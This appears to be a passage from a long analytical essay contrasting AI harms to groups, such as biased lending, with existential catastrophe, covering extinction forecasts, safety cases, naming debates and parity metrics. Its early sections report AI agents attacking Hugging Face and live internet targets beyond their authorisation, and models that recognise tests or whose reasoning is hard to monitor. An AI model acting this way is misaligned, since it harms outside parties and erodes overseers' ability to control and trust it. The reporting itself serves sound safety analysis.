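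People who fear extinction can reply that the agents' motive is part of the problem. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts intermediate steps like breaking into a stranger's computers, even when the goal is as ordinary as a test score. This is a fair point about how such behaviour begins, but it does not show that the agents could have kept control of what they took, or that they would have harmed people to do so.

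Near misses are more informative in industries that understand their accidents. After a fault at a nuclear plant, engineers can list the remaining barriers between that fault and a meltdown, estimate the chance that each would have failed, and combine the estimates. Nobody can list the barriers between the Hugging Face attack and human extinction. The agents in that attack were also exchanging messages, so their decisions were not independent. Their 700 failures out of 1,200 are therefore statistically closer to one failure than to 700, and do not mean that agents have a 58 percent failure rate.

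On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total. That is 8 percent of runs, with an interval of roughly 4 to 15 percent if the runs were independent and alike. Runs with different models are not quite alike, and all of these runs used the same challenge, so the rate does not apply to agents in general.

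Researchers can also turn an incident into a new test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted decoy targets that the models had no permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

AISI tested the same tendency in Astra differently, by simulating a hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The zero in OpenAI's test therefore applies to only one kind of situation, and OpenAI cautions against drawing broader conclusions from it.

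The 12 percent figure is also open to doubt because Astra often considered that AISI's exercise might be a simulation, which it was. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the result is weaker evidence of real danger. However, AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking unauthorised action, so a model that recognises tests can still misbehave in the real world if it mistakes a real situation for a test.

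### Forecasts of extinction

Some people estimate the probability of extinction directly, without the intermediate evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made political forecasting more rigorous by asking for precise predictions with deadlines and then checking them. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting until the deadline to check a prediction is of little use when the prediction is human extinction.

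The Forecasting Research Institute held the best-known forecasting tournament on existential risk in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Its participants included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and specialists in particular risks. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports that the AI specialists' forecasts remained far from the superforecasters'. Both groups turned out to have underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more.

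Newer estimates include those from a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, whose results came out only in September 2026, according to Smartmania. Cybernews, a technology publication, surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Harford covers the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock that uses AI systems as forecasters. He also quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic.

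| Who made the estimate | What would happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| 1,489 respondents to AI Impacts | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Not reported | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Cybernews's 103 researchers | AI causes a catastrophe | This century | More than four in ten said at least 10% |
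| Svenska Dagbladet's 50 experts | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control | 2050 | From "low" to 60–80% |
| AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |

Estimates vary partly because the questions cover different outcomes. A takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would count in the AI Impacts survey but not in the tournament's question about extinction. A plague that killed a billion people would count for the AI forecasters, even if humanity recovered. People also misstate the deadlines. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which makes his claim considerably more alarming.

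The estimates also depend on who gives them. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and those who worry about the subject may be more likely to answer. The highest figures in the Nordic survey came from three mathematics professors at one university. Other respondents thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group declined to give an estimate because too little is known. Averaging the estimates leaves out this last group, although their answer may be the most defensible.

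Careful people who answer the same question still differ by a factor of ten or more, as the tournament showed. One reason is that an extinction scenario has many steps. Developers must build a system more capable than people, its goals must conflict with human goals, it must escape control, people must fail to stop it, and the damage must be permanent. Someone who gives each of these five steps an 80 percent chance, given the ones before, gets 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. Someone who gives each step 40 percent gets 1 percent. Another reason is that people tend to start from different places. A forecaster may begin with how rarely predictions of doom come true, while an AI researcher may begin with what a superhuman system could do. Weather forecasters who disagreed this way would soon learn from the weather whose method worked better, but people who forecast extinction get no such feedback.

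The AI forecasting project also predicts smaller disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, because these may happen often enough to check the forecasts. This approach has difficulty with tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses, which averages over ordinary cases do not show. A disaster that kills eight billion people is 8 million times as large as one that kills a thousand. If the chance of a disaster falls in proportion to its size, the larger one is 8 million times less likely. If the chance falls with the square root of the size, the larger one is only about 2,800 times less likely. A few small disasters could not show which rule is right. Perhaps neither rule applies, because an AI takeover would differ from an industrial accident in more than size.

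Shendruk objects that the extinction percentages have no data behind them and make a wild claim seem authoritative. She is right that they are not measurements. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls 10 percent "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. An estimate close to zero has no data behind it either, so the lack of data doesn't show that the risk is low.

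Estimates given in words instead of numbers are also uncertain. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Readers could take that to mean 1 percent or 30 percent.

Even the lowest estimate in the table, a 0.38 percent chance of eight billion deaths, amounts to 30 million expected deaths, so a government might want to act without settling whether the superforecasters or the specialists are right. But this argument depends on the 0.38 percent being accurate, and people have little practice in telling a chance of one in 300 from one in 30,000. At one in 30,000, the expected deaths fall to about 270,000.

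### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs have long had to write them. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several kinds of argument an AI developer could make, including that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try even if it could.

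The bank's main claim might be that its agent will not cause serious damage outside the bank this year. Results like AISI's could help show whether the agent is able to cause such damage, and attacks on the sandbox could help show whether the bank could stop it. The 2,000 clean runs would support the claim that the agent won't try. To write out this argument, the bank must state the assumptions behind each piece of evidence, including that the agent did not recognise the tests. A reviewer can then challenge that assumption directly, which is harder when the bank only publishes a list of scores.

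OpenAI's reasons for releasing Astra follow the same pattern. OpenAI had classed the model as Critical, so it could no longer argue that Astra was unable to carry out serious cyberattacks. It relied instead on limiting access to the most advanced abilities, on training Astra to refuse harmful requests and respect restrictions, and on monitors that can stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI concluded that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". But Astra often recognised when its behaviour was being tested, and its reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI disclosed both weaknesses, which affect the arguments it now depends on most.

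A safety case can also convince the people who write it that there is nothing to worry about. In 2006 a British military aircraft that had a safety case, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

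Haddon-Cave could check the argument against what happened to the aircraft. With an existential catastrophe, reviewers would have to find the mistake beforehand, which requires access to the system and freedom to publish what they find. METR had a good deal of access to Sol and says that OpenAI's review of its report did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, and METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

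## Where the difference between the two lies

The standard examples of the two kinds of harm, a refused mortgage and human extinction, differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. The refusal happens now, leaves a record and affects one family, which may get a loan elsewhere. Extinction has never happened, would affect everyone and would be permanent. Researchers have proposed several differences as the important one, often while describing a dispute between two groups of colleagues. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called these groups "presentists" and "futurists".

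Four harder cases help to pull the differences apart:

- Someone uses an AI model to design a disease that kills people of one ethnic group, say 20 million of them, and spares everyone else. Such a weapon may be impossible, because ethnic groups share most of their genetic variation, but suppose it works.
- A government lets an AI system allocate vaccines. The system stops supplying a remote island because delivery costs too much per dose, and an epidemic kills all 800 members of the people who live there.
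- A hereditary caste controls the AI systems that run the police and the army, and uses them to keep everybody else in a lower position for ever.
- An AI system that researchers expect to exist within a few years takes control of the world and kills everyone.

The disease and the island deaths are by definition group harms but not existential catastrophes, because humanity would recover. The takeover is an existential catastrophe but not a group harm, because it kills everyone alike. Caste rule is a group harm, and also an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys humanity's prospects. A proposed dividing line is a good shorthand if it sorts these cases the same way.

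### Near or distant in time

People most often separate the two aims by when the harm would occur. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, describe a debate split between immediate or imminent challenges, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and longer-term, less certain ones, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They consider it a mistake to treat these as disconnected, partly because policies and research directions chosen now could affect much later outcomes.

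Separating the two aims by date doesn't work for an AI takeover, which could be both existential and near. The mathematician Olle Häggström wants to drop the term "long-term" for this reason. According to his 2024 paper, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, until about 2021 people usually expected AI capable of threatening human control to be decades away. The most ambitious analysis had a median of three decades from 2020, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. A definition based on dates would have to change with every new forecast, even though a takeover would be no less existential if those forecasters are wrong and it comes in 2070.

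Group harms can also last a long time. The effects that Aaronson and colleagues attribute to the redlining maps of the 1930s were still visible in 1980. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to calling bias and inequality "short term". They argue that the label is inaccurate, because these problems will be around for the foreseeable future, and that it can make the people who work on them sound short-sighted.

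The terms "near-term" and "long-term" have several meanings. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers use them to describe how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain the effects are, and how extreme they are. All four are matters of degree, and a single author may switch between them. For example, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly when AI is much more advanced.

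This ambiguity can confuse a debate. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem today.

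It works a little better to divide the harms by technology than by date, so that today's AI systems harm groups and only much more advanced ones could destroy humanity's prospects. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) held that the AI of their day was too limited to pose an existential risk, but that a system could pose one without matching human intelligence. More advanced systems can still discriminate, however. The caste might need far better AI than exists today, and it would use that AI to harm a group.

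### Certain or speculative

Researchers can count the victims of many group harms, while the case for existential catastrophe relies on reasoning about events that have not happened. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has set foot there, so he saw no way to work on the problem productively.

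Whether a harm is speculative does not separate the two aims, because harms to specific groups can be speculative too. Nobody has made a disease engineered to target one group, and it may be impossible, but it would be one of the worst group harms imaginable. A model that a bank plans to use next year could also harm a group, though that is still uncertain. Evidence about a harm can change while the harm itself stays the same. For example, the attack on Hugging Face made escapes by AI agents less speculative, but it did not change the meaning of existential catastrophe.

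Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty mainly as a reason for choosing one research topic over another. Some people prefer well-understood problems, while others accept more speculation because the stakes are higher. Extreme problems tend to be less certain, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest this tension is a central cause of the split between the two communities.

One difference in the evidence does follow from the definitions. Historians can count the peoples who have died out, because others survived to record their disappearance. A researcher could use that history to estimate how often small peoples disappear, and therefore how much danger the islanders were in. Nobody can ever compile such a record for human extinction, because it would leave no survivors.

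### Small or large, reversible or not

According to Kasirzadeh, writers usually distinguish existential from social risks by how widely the harm spreads (locality) and whether civilisation can recover from it (severity).

The number of victims is a poor guide to whether a harm is existential. The engineered disease kills 400,000 times as many people as California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, and a harm to women everywhere could affect four billion, but the caste could take permanent control without bloodshed. Lawmakers also can't neatly assign large harms to one set of rules and group harms to another. The disease could fall under the California act as a biological weapon, and it would also be genocide under the 1948 convention, which covers killing members of an ethnic group with intent to destroy the group, in whole or in part.

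Permanence is a better guide, but the island people cannot recover either, and for them the loss is as complete as extinction would be for humanity. Bristow and colleagues note that many researchers who study social harms use "existential" more broadly, for risks to the existence of particular individuals or communities. The island deaths are not existential in Ord's and Bostrom's sense. The 800 victims are one in ten million of the people alive, and although a language and a way of life are gone, nearly all of humanity's possible futures are still open. Both uses of the word refer to permanent loss, but the narrower one applies only to humanity as a whole.

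The distinction between existential catastrophe and group harm should specify who has to recover. Humanity as a whole cannot recover from an existential catastrophe, while harm to a group may be permanent or temporary for that group.

Caste rule remains hard to classify even with this correction. If the ruling caste is 5 percent of the population and everyone else lives in misery, humanity's prospects are ruined. If instead the oppressed caste is 5 percent, or 400 million people, and the rest flourish, the answer depends on how welfare is weighed. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare might conclude that most of humanity's potential is intact, while someone who gives priority to the worst off might deny that a society has kept its potential if it can never free those 400 million. Ord's definition sets no threshold, so a permanent group harm can gradually become an existential catastrophe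 as it covers more people.

Prunkl and Whittlestone raise a milder version when they ask how injustices that current algorithms perpetuate might have long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. A postcode model at a single bank would not have such consequences, because a court or a competitor could undo most of the damage. The damage would be permanent only if something stopped people from ever correcting it.

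### Caused by society or by the technology

Bristow and colleagues describe, without endorsing, two stereotypes of AI researchers, which they call Ethics and Alignment. Researchers in the Ethics stereotype see the harms of AI as social in origin, because the technology reflects and amplifies existing prejudice and inequality. Those in the Alignment stereotype see the harms as technical, because complicated human goals are hard to express in code.

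Most of the examples have both human and technical causes. The postcode model redlined because loan officers had been prejudiced and because a learning procedure found a proxy for race. The engineered disease requires a murderer as well as a capable model. Even the takeover might happen because companies racing each other released a system they had not tested properly.

Some existential catastrophes might involve no technical fault. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, every AI system could do what its owner wanted while people lost their influence. Group harms can also have physical causes. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, overestimate it more often in patients with dark skin. The problem was also partly social, because manufacturers could have noticed the error sooner by testing on more dark-skinned patients.

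People can use the cause of a harm to decide where to intervene, but not to tell which of the two harms they are dealing with. Bristow and colleagues also find that people on both sides worry about some of the same root causes, including competitive pressure, limited accountability and the difficulty of controlling AI.

### Comparative or absolute

Identifying harm to a specific group often requires comparing it with other groups, whereas an existential catastrophe is just as bad if it affects everyone equally. Extinction, for example, would satisfy every parity metric because the death rate would be 100 percent in each group.

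Bristow and colleagues see a similar difference in the values behind the research. In their view, the Alignment agenda is mainly utilitarian and aims to protect the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the Ethics agenda gives priority to those who bear the heaviest burdens, or aims at equality.

Comparing groups can help to identify a group harm, but it isn't always necessary, and it can't rule out an existential catastrophe. The engineered disease is a group harm because the killer selected the victims by ethnicity, and we can see what is wrong with it without comparing death rates. Caste rule necessarily involves a comparison, because castes are ranked against each other, but it can also be an existential catastrophe.

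Two separate questions remain from the proposed distinctions. The first is whether the harm falls on people because of their group or disproportionately on that group. The second is whether humanity can recover.

| | Humanity can recover | Humanity cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| The harm falls on a group | Redlining, the engineered disease, the island deaths | Permanent caste rule over most people |
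| The harm falls on everyone alike | A worldwide blackout that hurts all groups equally | An AI takeover that kills everyone |

A blackout that harmed everyone equally is unlikely, because poorer people usually suffer more in disasters. Most global catastrophes would therefore also harm some groups more than others. How much harm a catastrophe does and how unequally that harm falls are still separate questions, and someone who cares about both has to ask each one.

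### The false binary

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other researchers objected that the letter focused too much on speculative risks and too little on harms the industry was already causing. Bristow and colleagues call this division of researchers into two camps a false binary.

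The paper warns of what political scientists call ideological sorting, in which people's opinions on separate questions come to depend on which group they belong to. Sorted groups stereotype each other more easily. They also contain fewer "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side when they think it is right. The paper compares this danger to the politicisation of climate change and COVID-19, which weakened the response to both.

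Views on AI are more varied than a split between these two aims. People also disagree about whether AI will soon be able to do most economically useful work, whether developers should release their models openly, and whether companies benefit from talk of extinction. A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. A researcher might fear extinction and also work full time on biased lending software. Someone else might think that critics exaggerate both problems and that developers should move faster.

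The criticism is fair as a description of people, but the harms can still be distinct. A hospital's heart and cancer departments share equipment and sometimes patients, but they treat different diseases. Häggström is also comparing fields of research, rather than harms, when he describes the difference between AI ethics and AI safety as mostly one of emphasis.

Bristow and colleagues also acknowledge that, stereotypes aside, the two communities do disagree. The Alignment community generally thinks that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while people in Ethics consider this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Two people can agree on what would count as an existential catastrophe and still give probabilities for it that differ by a factor of a thousand. Much of the argument over priorities follows from this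 disagreement about likelihood.

### How "AI safety" came to cover both

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and one of AISI's founding research directors, belongs to the community that worries about extinction. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026), he recalls that the term "AI safety" came into use around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make the concern about extinction more respectable by broadening it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that drew many of its illustrations from an imaginary cleaning robot.

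People then began to distinguish "short-term" from "long-term" safety. They put fairness in the short-term category alongside self-driving cars, though Krueger says the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other. He also disliked the assumption that extinction must be far off.

The term "AI safety" attracted researchers who did not work on extinction. When Krueger joined AISI, his fellow research director Yarin Gal called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. "Existential safety" refers to the part of AI safety concerned with existential catastrophe. People worried about extinction had popularised the term to counter this dilution of "AI safety", and Krueger had used it in the 2020 paper with Andrew Critch.

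The meaning of "alignment" changed in the same way. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger's companion essay, researchers coined the term for the problem of building an AI system that people can trust not to act against them. Later, GPT-3, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, could perform many tasks but did not reliably follow instructions. Developers then used alignment techniques to turn such models into usable products, and "alignment" came to mean getting a language model to do what people want. A model can fail at that because it lacks the ability, which is a different problem from working against its users.

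Krueger thinks people are again using "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, although the term also covers a wider set of concerns, including many of those in the report by Bengio and colleagues. He argues that in the United States, the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry have conflated AI safety with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, autonomous weapons and extinction. He says early safety work on language models made this easier because racial and gender bias were among its main targets. Some organisations have switched to the term "AI security", including AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

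This account comes from one participant, Krueger, who presents the motive for the original broadening as his own interpretation. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) maintain that the narrow meaning is as old as the phrase. Both accounts could be right if the people who adopted "AI safety" cared mainly about extinction but deliberately chose a term that could cover other harms too.

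### One concept for all harm from AI

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broad meaning. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that in practice the field often follows one of two narrower ideas.

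The Catastrophic Conception treats AI safety as wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find it in prominent researchers' definitions and in how organisations describe themselves. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in systems such as aircraft, estimates how likely they are, and recommends ways to reduce the risk.

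At the imaginary bank, the Safety Conception covers research on both the lending gap and containing the agent. The Catastrophic Conception excludes research on the lending gap. The Engineering Conception could include both, but excludes work that does not use engineering methods, such as philosophical arguments about instrumental convergence or proposals to license powerful models.

The Safety Conception leaves out work whose main purpose is something other than reducing harm, such as deciding who may legitimately hold power, securing justice for someone an AI system has already harmed, or using AI to create new forms of political representation.

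Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, the method of working out which concept it would be best to have rather than what people currently mean. They judge each conception of AI safety by how well it explains why typical research in the field belongs together and how well it helps to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

On explanation, Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that most technical AI safety research involves experiments on existing models. Researchers study how a model works inside, how to train it on human preferences and how well it resists attack, and none of this has a special connection to catastrophe. They add that grave and ordinary harms are continuous. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text it learned from contained both. Similarly, they regard AI that permanently deprives citizens of political power as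 a scaled-up version of the damage to democracy that researchers already study.

The argument about reducing harm involves three imagined research communities, each organised around one of the conceptions. The community that follows the Safety Conception ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and governments consult experts on the same basis. The other two communities automatically give less priority to some useful work.

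They also describe how the Catastrophic Conception can act as a kind of gatekeeping. If two teams run similar experiments on an existing model, but only one claims that the results should carry over to future systems, then only that team counts as doing AI safety research, even though its claim is separate from the experiment and may be weak. Companies could also exploit this narrow meaning of AI safety by talking about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation, a practice known as safety-washing.

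The continuity argument is convincing for hate speech and bomb instructions, but it does not extend to every harm. The postcode model redlined because neighbourhoods were segregated, while a takeover would require an AI system that pursues a goal over a long period and evades control. These harms have little in common except that both involve an AI system. Even harms with a common cause may need different tests. A developer could filter hate speech and bomb instructions out of the same training data, but would still have to test for each separately.

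The comparison of the three communities has a bigger weakness. Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that the community with the broad concept sets priorities ideally, and then find that it does best. A broad definition doesn't ensure that people rank projects well. Reviewers might prefer fashionable problems or ones with quick, measurable results. Showing that the broad concept reduces harm would require evidence about how real funders and governments behave when they adopt it.

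### Would work on catastrophes lose priority?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that their proposal would give work on catastrophes less priority and so leave everyone less safe. They reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevents more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't, in which case a community that always puts it first is probably making people less safe.

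The reply is logically sound, but a funder would find it hard to apply. For example, a funder might have to choose between a project that would prevent 850 unjustified mortgage refusals and one that would slightly lower the chance of human extinction.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected deaths prevented, people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting 70 trillion future people |
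|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 70 million |
| One in a trillion | 0.008 | 70 |

If the extinction project reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million, it seems clearly better than the mortgage project. At one in a trillion, the mortgage project is better if the funder counts only people alive now, but probably not if future people count equally. Nobody can measure which reduction is closer to the truth, and philosophers disagree about how much future people should count, so judging each project on its merits leaves most of the original dispute unresolved.

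A supporter of the narrow conception could argue that when the numbers are this uncertain, reviewers will come to favour projects whose results they can check. A separate budget for work on catastrophes would guard against this. The same reasoning supports a separate budget for group harms, since a funder who accepted the 70 trillion figure might never fund anything except work on catastrophes.

Basing the whole field on harm raises another difficulty. On a person-affecting view, the loss that Parfit considered the worst part of extinction harms nobody, so it would fall outside the Safety Conception. Some wrongs to groups may fall outside it too, such as a racial insult to an applicant who then gets a cheaper loan elsewhere. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recognise part of this problem. They note that it is disputed whether researchers can measure fairness at all, and that this bears on whether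 work on fairness is a form of harm reduction.

### Separate names

The main argument for separate names is clarity. If a company announces that its model passed a safety evaluation, a reader can't tell whether the testers looked at loan decisions or at cyberattacks, and a system could do well on one test and badly on the other. Critch and Krueger concentrated on extinction rather than on all global catastrophes partly because it is a relatively concrete outcome that people broadly agree is important to avoid.

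Vague terms can also make a situation look better than it is, which is Krueger's complaint about "alignment". A developer may call a model aligned because it usually follows instructions, and listeners may conclude that nobody needs to worry about losing control of it. "Safe" can mislead in the same way, because a system can be safe in either sense and unsafe in the other. For example, a bank might call its system safe because the agent stayed in its sandbox, even though the loan model was turning away Black applicants.

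The main objection is to reserving the word "safety", used on its own, for preventing extinction. Bristow and colleagues argue that this implies that AI bias, for example in policing, is not a safety issue for the people it affects. If face-recognition software matches the wrong man and armed officers arrest him, he is in physical danger.

Critch and Krueger explain that researchers often left fairness out of AI safety because many problems of fairness, accountability and transparency do not pose an immediate and direct risk to people's bodies or even their physical property. They accept that such problems could become matters of existential safety if AI grows much more powerful. Their explanation fits the refused mortgage reasonably well, but not the arrest or the vaccine system that abandoned the island. Some discrimination is therefore a safety problem even if safety is defined as strictly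 physical.

This objection succeeds against using "AI safety" only for work on extinction. It is much weaker against "existential safety", which explicitly names one part of the field. The other common labels also have problems. Bristow and colleagues point out that "ethics" is a misleading name for work on present harms, because how much we owe to future generations is also an ethical question. They add that "misalignment" can sound like a euphemism when the problem is a biased decision about someone's credit or criminal record.

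Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever it is called. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences and in the same journals, and they think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They worry that separation would keep useful ideas from spreading. But naming a particular harm does not require creating a separate department for it. A single team could test the bank's model for both redlining and dangerous behaviour, and report the two results under different headings.

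People also shorten names, which is a harder problem. The term "existential safety" was meant to prevent confusion, but by Krueger's account many people now just say "AI safety" again. Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend, instead of a new label, the habit of stating explicitly whether a project is about current or more advanced AI, and about immediate or long-term effects. Given the hard cases, it would also help to say who would suffer the harm and whether humanity could recover from it.

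People can also cooperate without agreeing on a name. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrow the legal idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. A civil rights lawyer and a researcher who fears extinction might both want outside auditors to have access to the bank's model, the lawyer to look for redlining and the researcher to find out what the agent can do.

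## Whether a good score on one says anything about the other

Suppose auditors find that the bank's loan model approves equally qualified Black and white applicants at the same rate. The bank publishes the result, and a customer who had been worried about the agent with internet access feels reassured, because she thinks a bank that took such care over its loans probably has a well-made model. Her reassurance is justified only if a good score on one aim makes a good score on the other more likely.

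A score is evidence about an aim only if it varies with whether the aim is met. A broken thermometer that always shows 20 degrees is correct on some days, but reading it doesn't help anyone decide whether to wear a coat. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of danger after the score = odds before × (chance of the score if dangerous / chance of the score if safe)

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. If a dangerous system and a safe one are equally likely to get the score, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

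### Extinction leaves no gap

Parity metrics vary with differences between groups, and extinction can happen without any difference. Imagine four epidemics in a world with two groups.

| Epidemic | Survivors in group A | Survivors in group B | Difference | Ratio (B / A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 99% | 90% | 9 points | 0.91 |
| Severe | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 0.50 |
| Worse | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 0.33 |
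| Extinction | 0% | 0% | 0 points | Undefined |

The difference in survival rates grows at first, then shrinks as fewer people are left in either group, and disappears when everyone is dead. Someone who looked only at this column would rank extinction as better than the mild epidemic. The ratio gets steadily worse until the last row, where it is undefined because it would require dividing zero by zero.

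A perfect parity score is therefore compatible with the worst possible outcome, so the score alone cannot show that a system is safe from catastrophe. The bank's score is even weaker evidence than the survival rates in this example, because it compares loan approvals and the auditors calculate it long before any catastrophe.

This argument describes only one case in which a parity score is good and the outcome is terrible, so parity scores may still be evidence about other catastrophes. For example, a comparison of political power between groups would reveal permanent caste rule. The argument also applies only to metrics that compare groups, and a simple count of the deaths in each group would show an extinction.

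### Levelling down

In *Equality or Priority?* (1991), Derek Parfit described a related objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself, which he called the levelling-down objection. On that view, if some people are blind and others can see, blinding the sighted would make things better in one way, even though it would help nobody. Extinction is the extreme case, since there would be no inequality if nobody were left.

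In *Inequality* (1993), Larry Temkin defends equality against the levelling-down objection. He accepts that blinding everyone would be better in one respect, but not overall, because equality is only one of the things that matter. He also rejects the person-affecting view that an outcome can't be better in any respect if it is better for nobody, which seems to give the objection its force. Anyone who thinks the worst part of extinction is the loss of people who will never be born has to reject that view too.

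Parfit and Temkin disagree about whether it would be in any way better for everyone to be blind than for only some people to be, but they agree that equality is not all that matters. A score that measures only equality is therefore not enough to judge a system overall.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that developers often achieve parity by levelling down, which means making results worse for the better-served group. Suppose a screening model detects 90 percent of cancers in one group of patients and 70 percent in another. The developer can equalise the rates by finding more cancers in the second group or by missing more in the first, and a parity metric gives both solutions the same perfect score. If each group has 1,000 patients with cancer, lowering the first group's rate to 70 percent means missing another 200 cancers in that group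 and finding no more in the second.

Sometimes one group has to lose for another to gain, as when a clinic has a fixed number of scans to share between them. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to cases where one group loses and no other group gains. They trace the problem to the habit of defining fairness only as the size of the gap between groups, which arose partly because people's welfare is harder to quantify. They propose that developers instead set a minimum rate for every group, such as detecting at least 85 percent of cancers in each.

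A minimum rate would also fix the problem with extinction, because extinction would fail a standard that at least 99 percent of each group survive. A minimum rate can detect harm that falls on everyone alike, but only the kind of harm it measures. A bank that promised to approve at least 80 percent of creditworthy applicants in each group would still learn only about its loans.

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes the same criticism through satire. In it, a company uses software to find lonely people over 60, whom drones collect and a factory turns into food. An audit finds that the software selects 44.6 percent of white men who are not transgender but far fewer people in most other groups, so the company gathers more data on the neglected groups and fixes the bias.

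The satire gives figures for thirty combinations of race and gender. After the fix, the gap between the most and least often selected groups shrinks from 44 percentage points to 16, but the average selection rate across the thirty, counting each equally, rises from 9 percent to 50 percent. White men are no safer than before. The numbers are fictional, so they are not evidence about real audits, but they illustrate how a parity score can improve while a system kills five times as many people. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) applies the same satire to language models that developers adapt to the values of different societies.

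### Harmless to humanity, harmful to a neighbourhood

A system can also be incapable of causing a catastrophe and still harm a group. The postcode model from the imaginary bank is little more than a list with two entries, "North: approve" and "South: refuse". It can't write code, plan or use the internet. It would fail every step of AISI's simulated network attack, the safest possible result on a capability test, but it turns away most of the bank's Black applicants.

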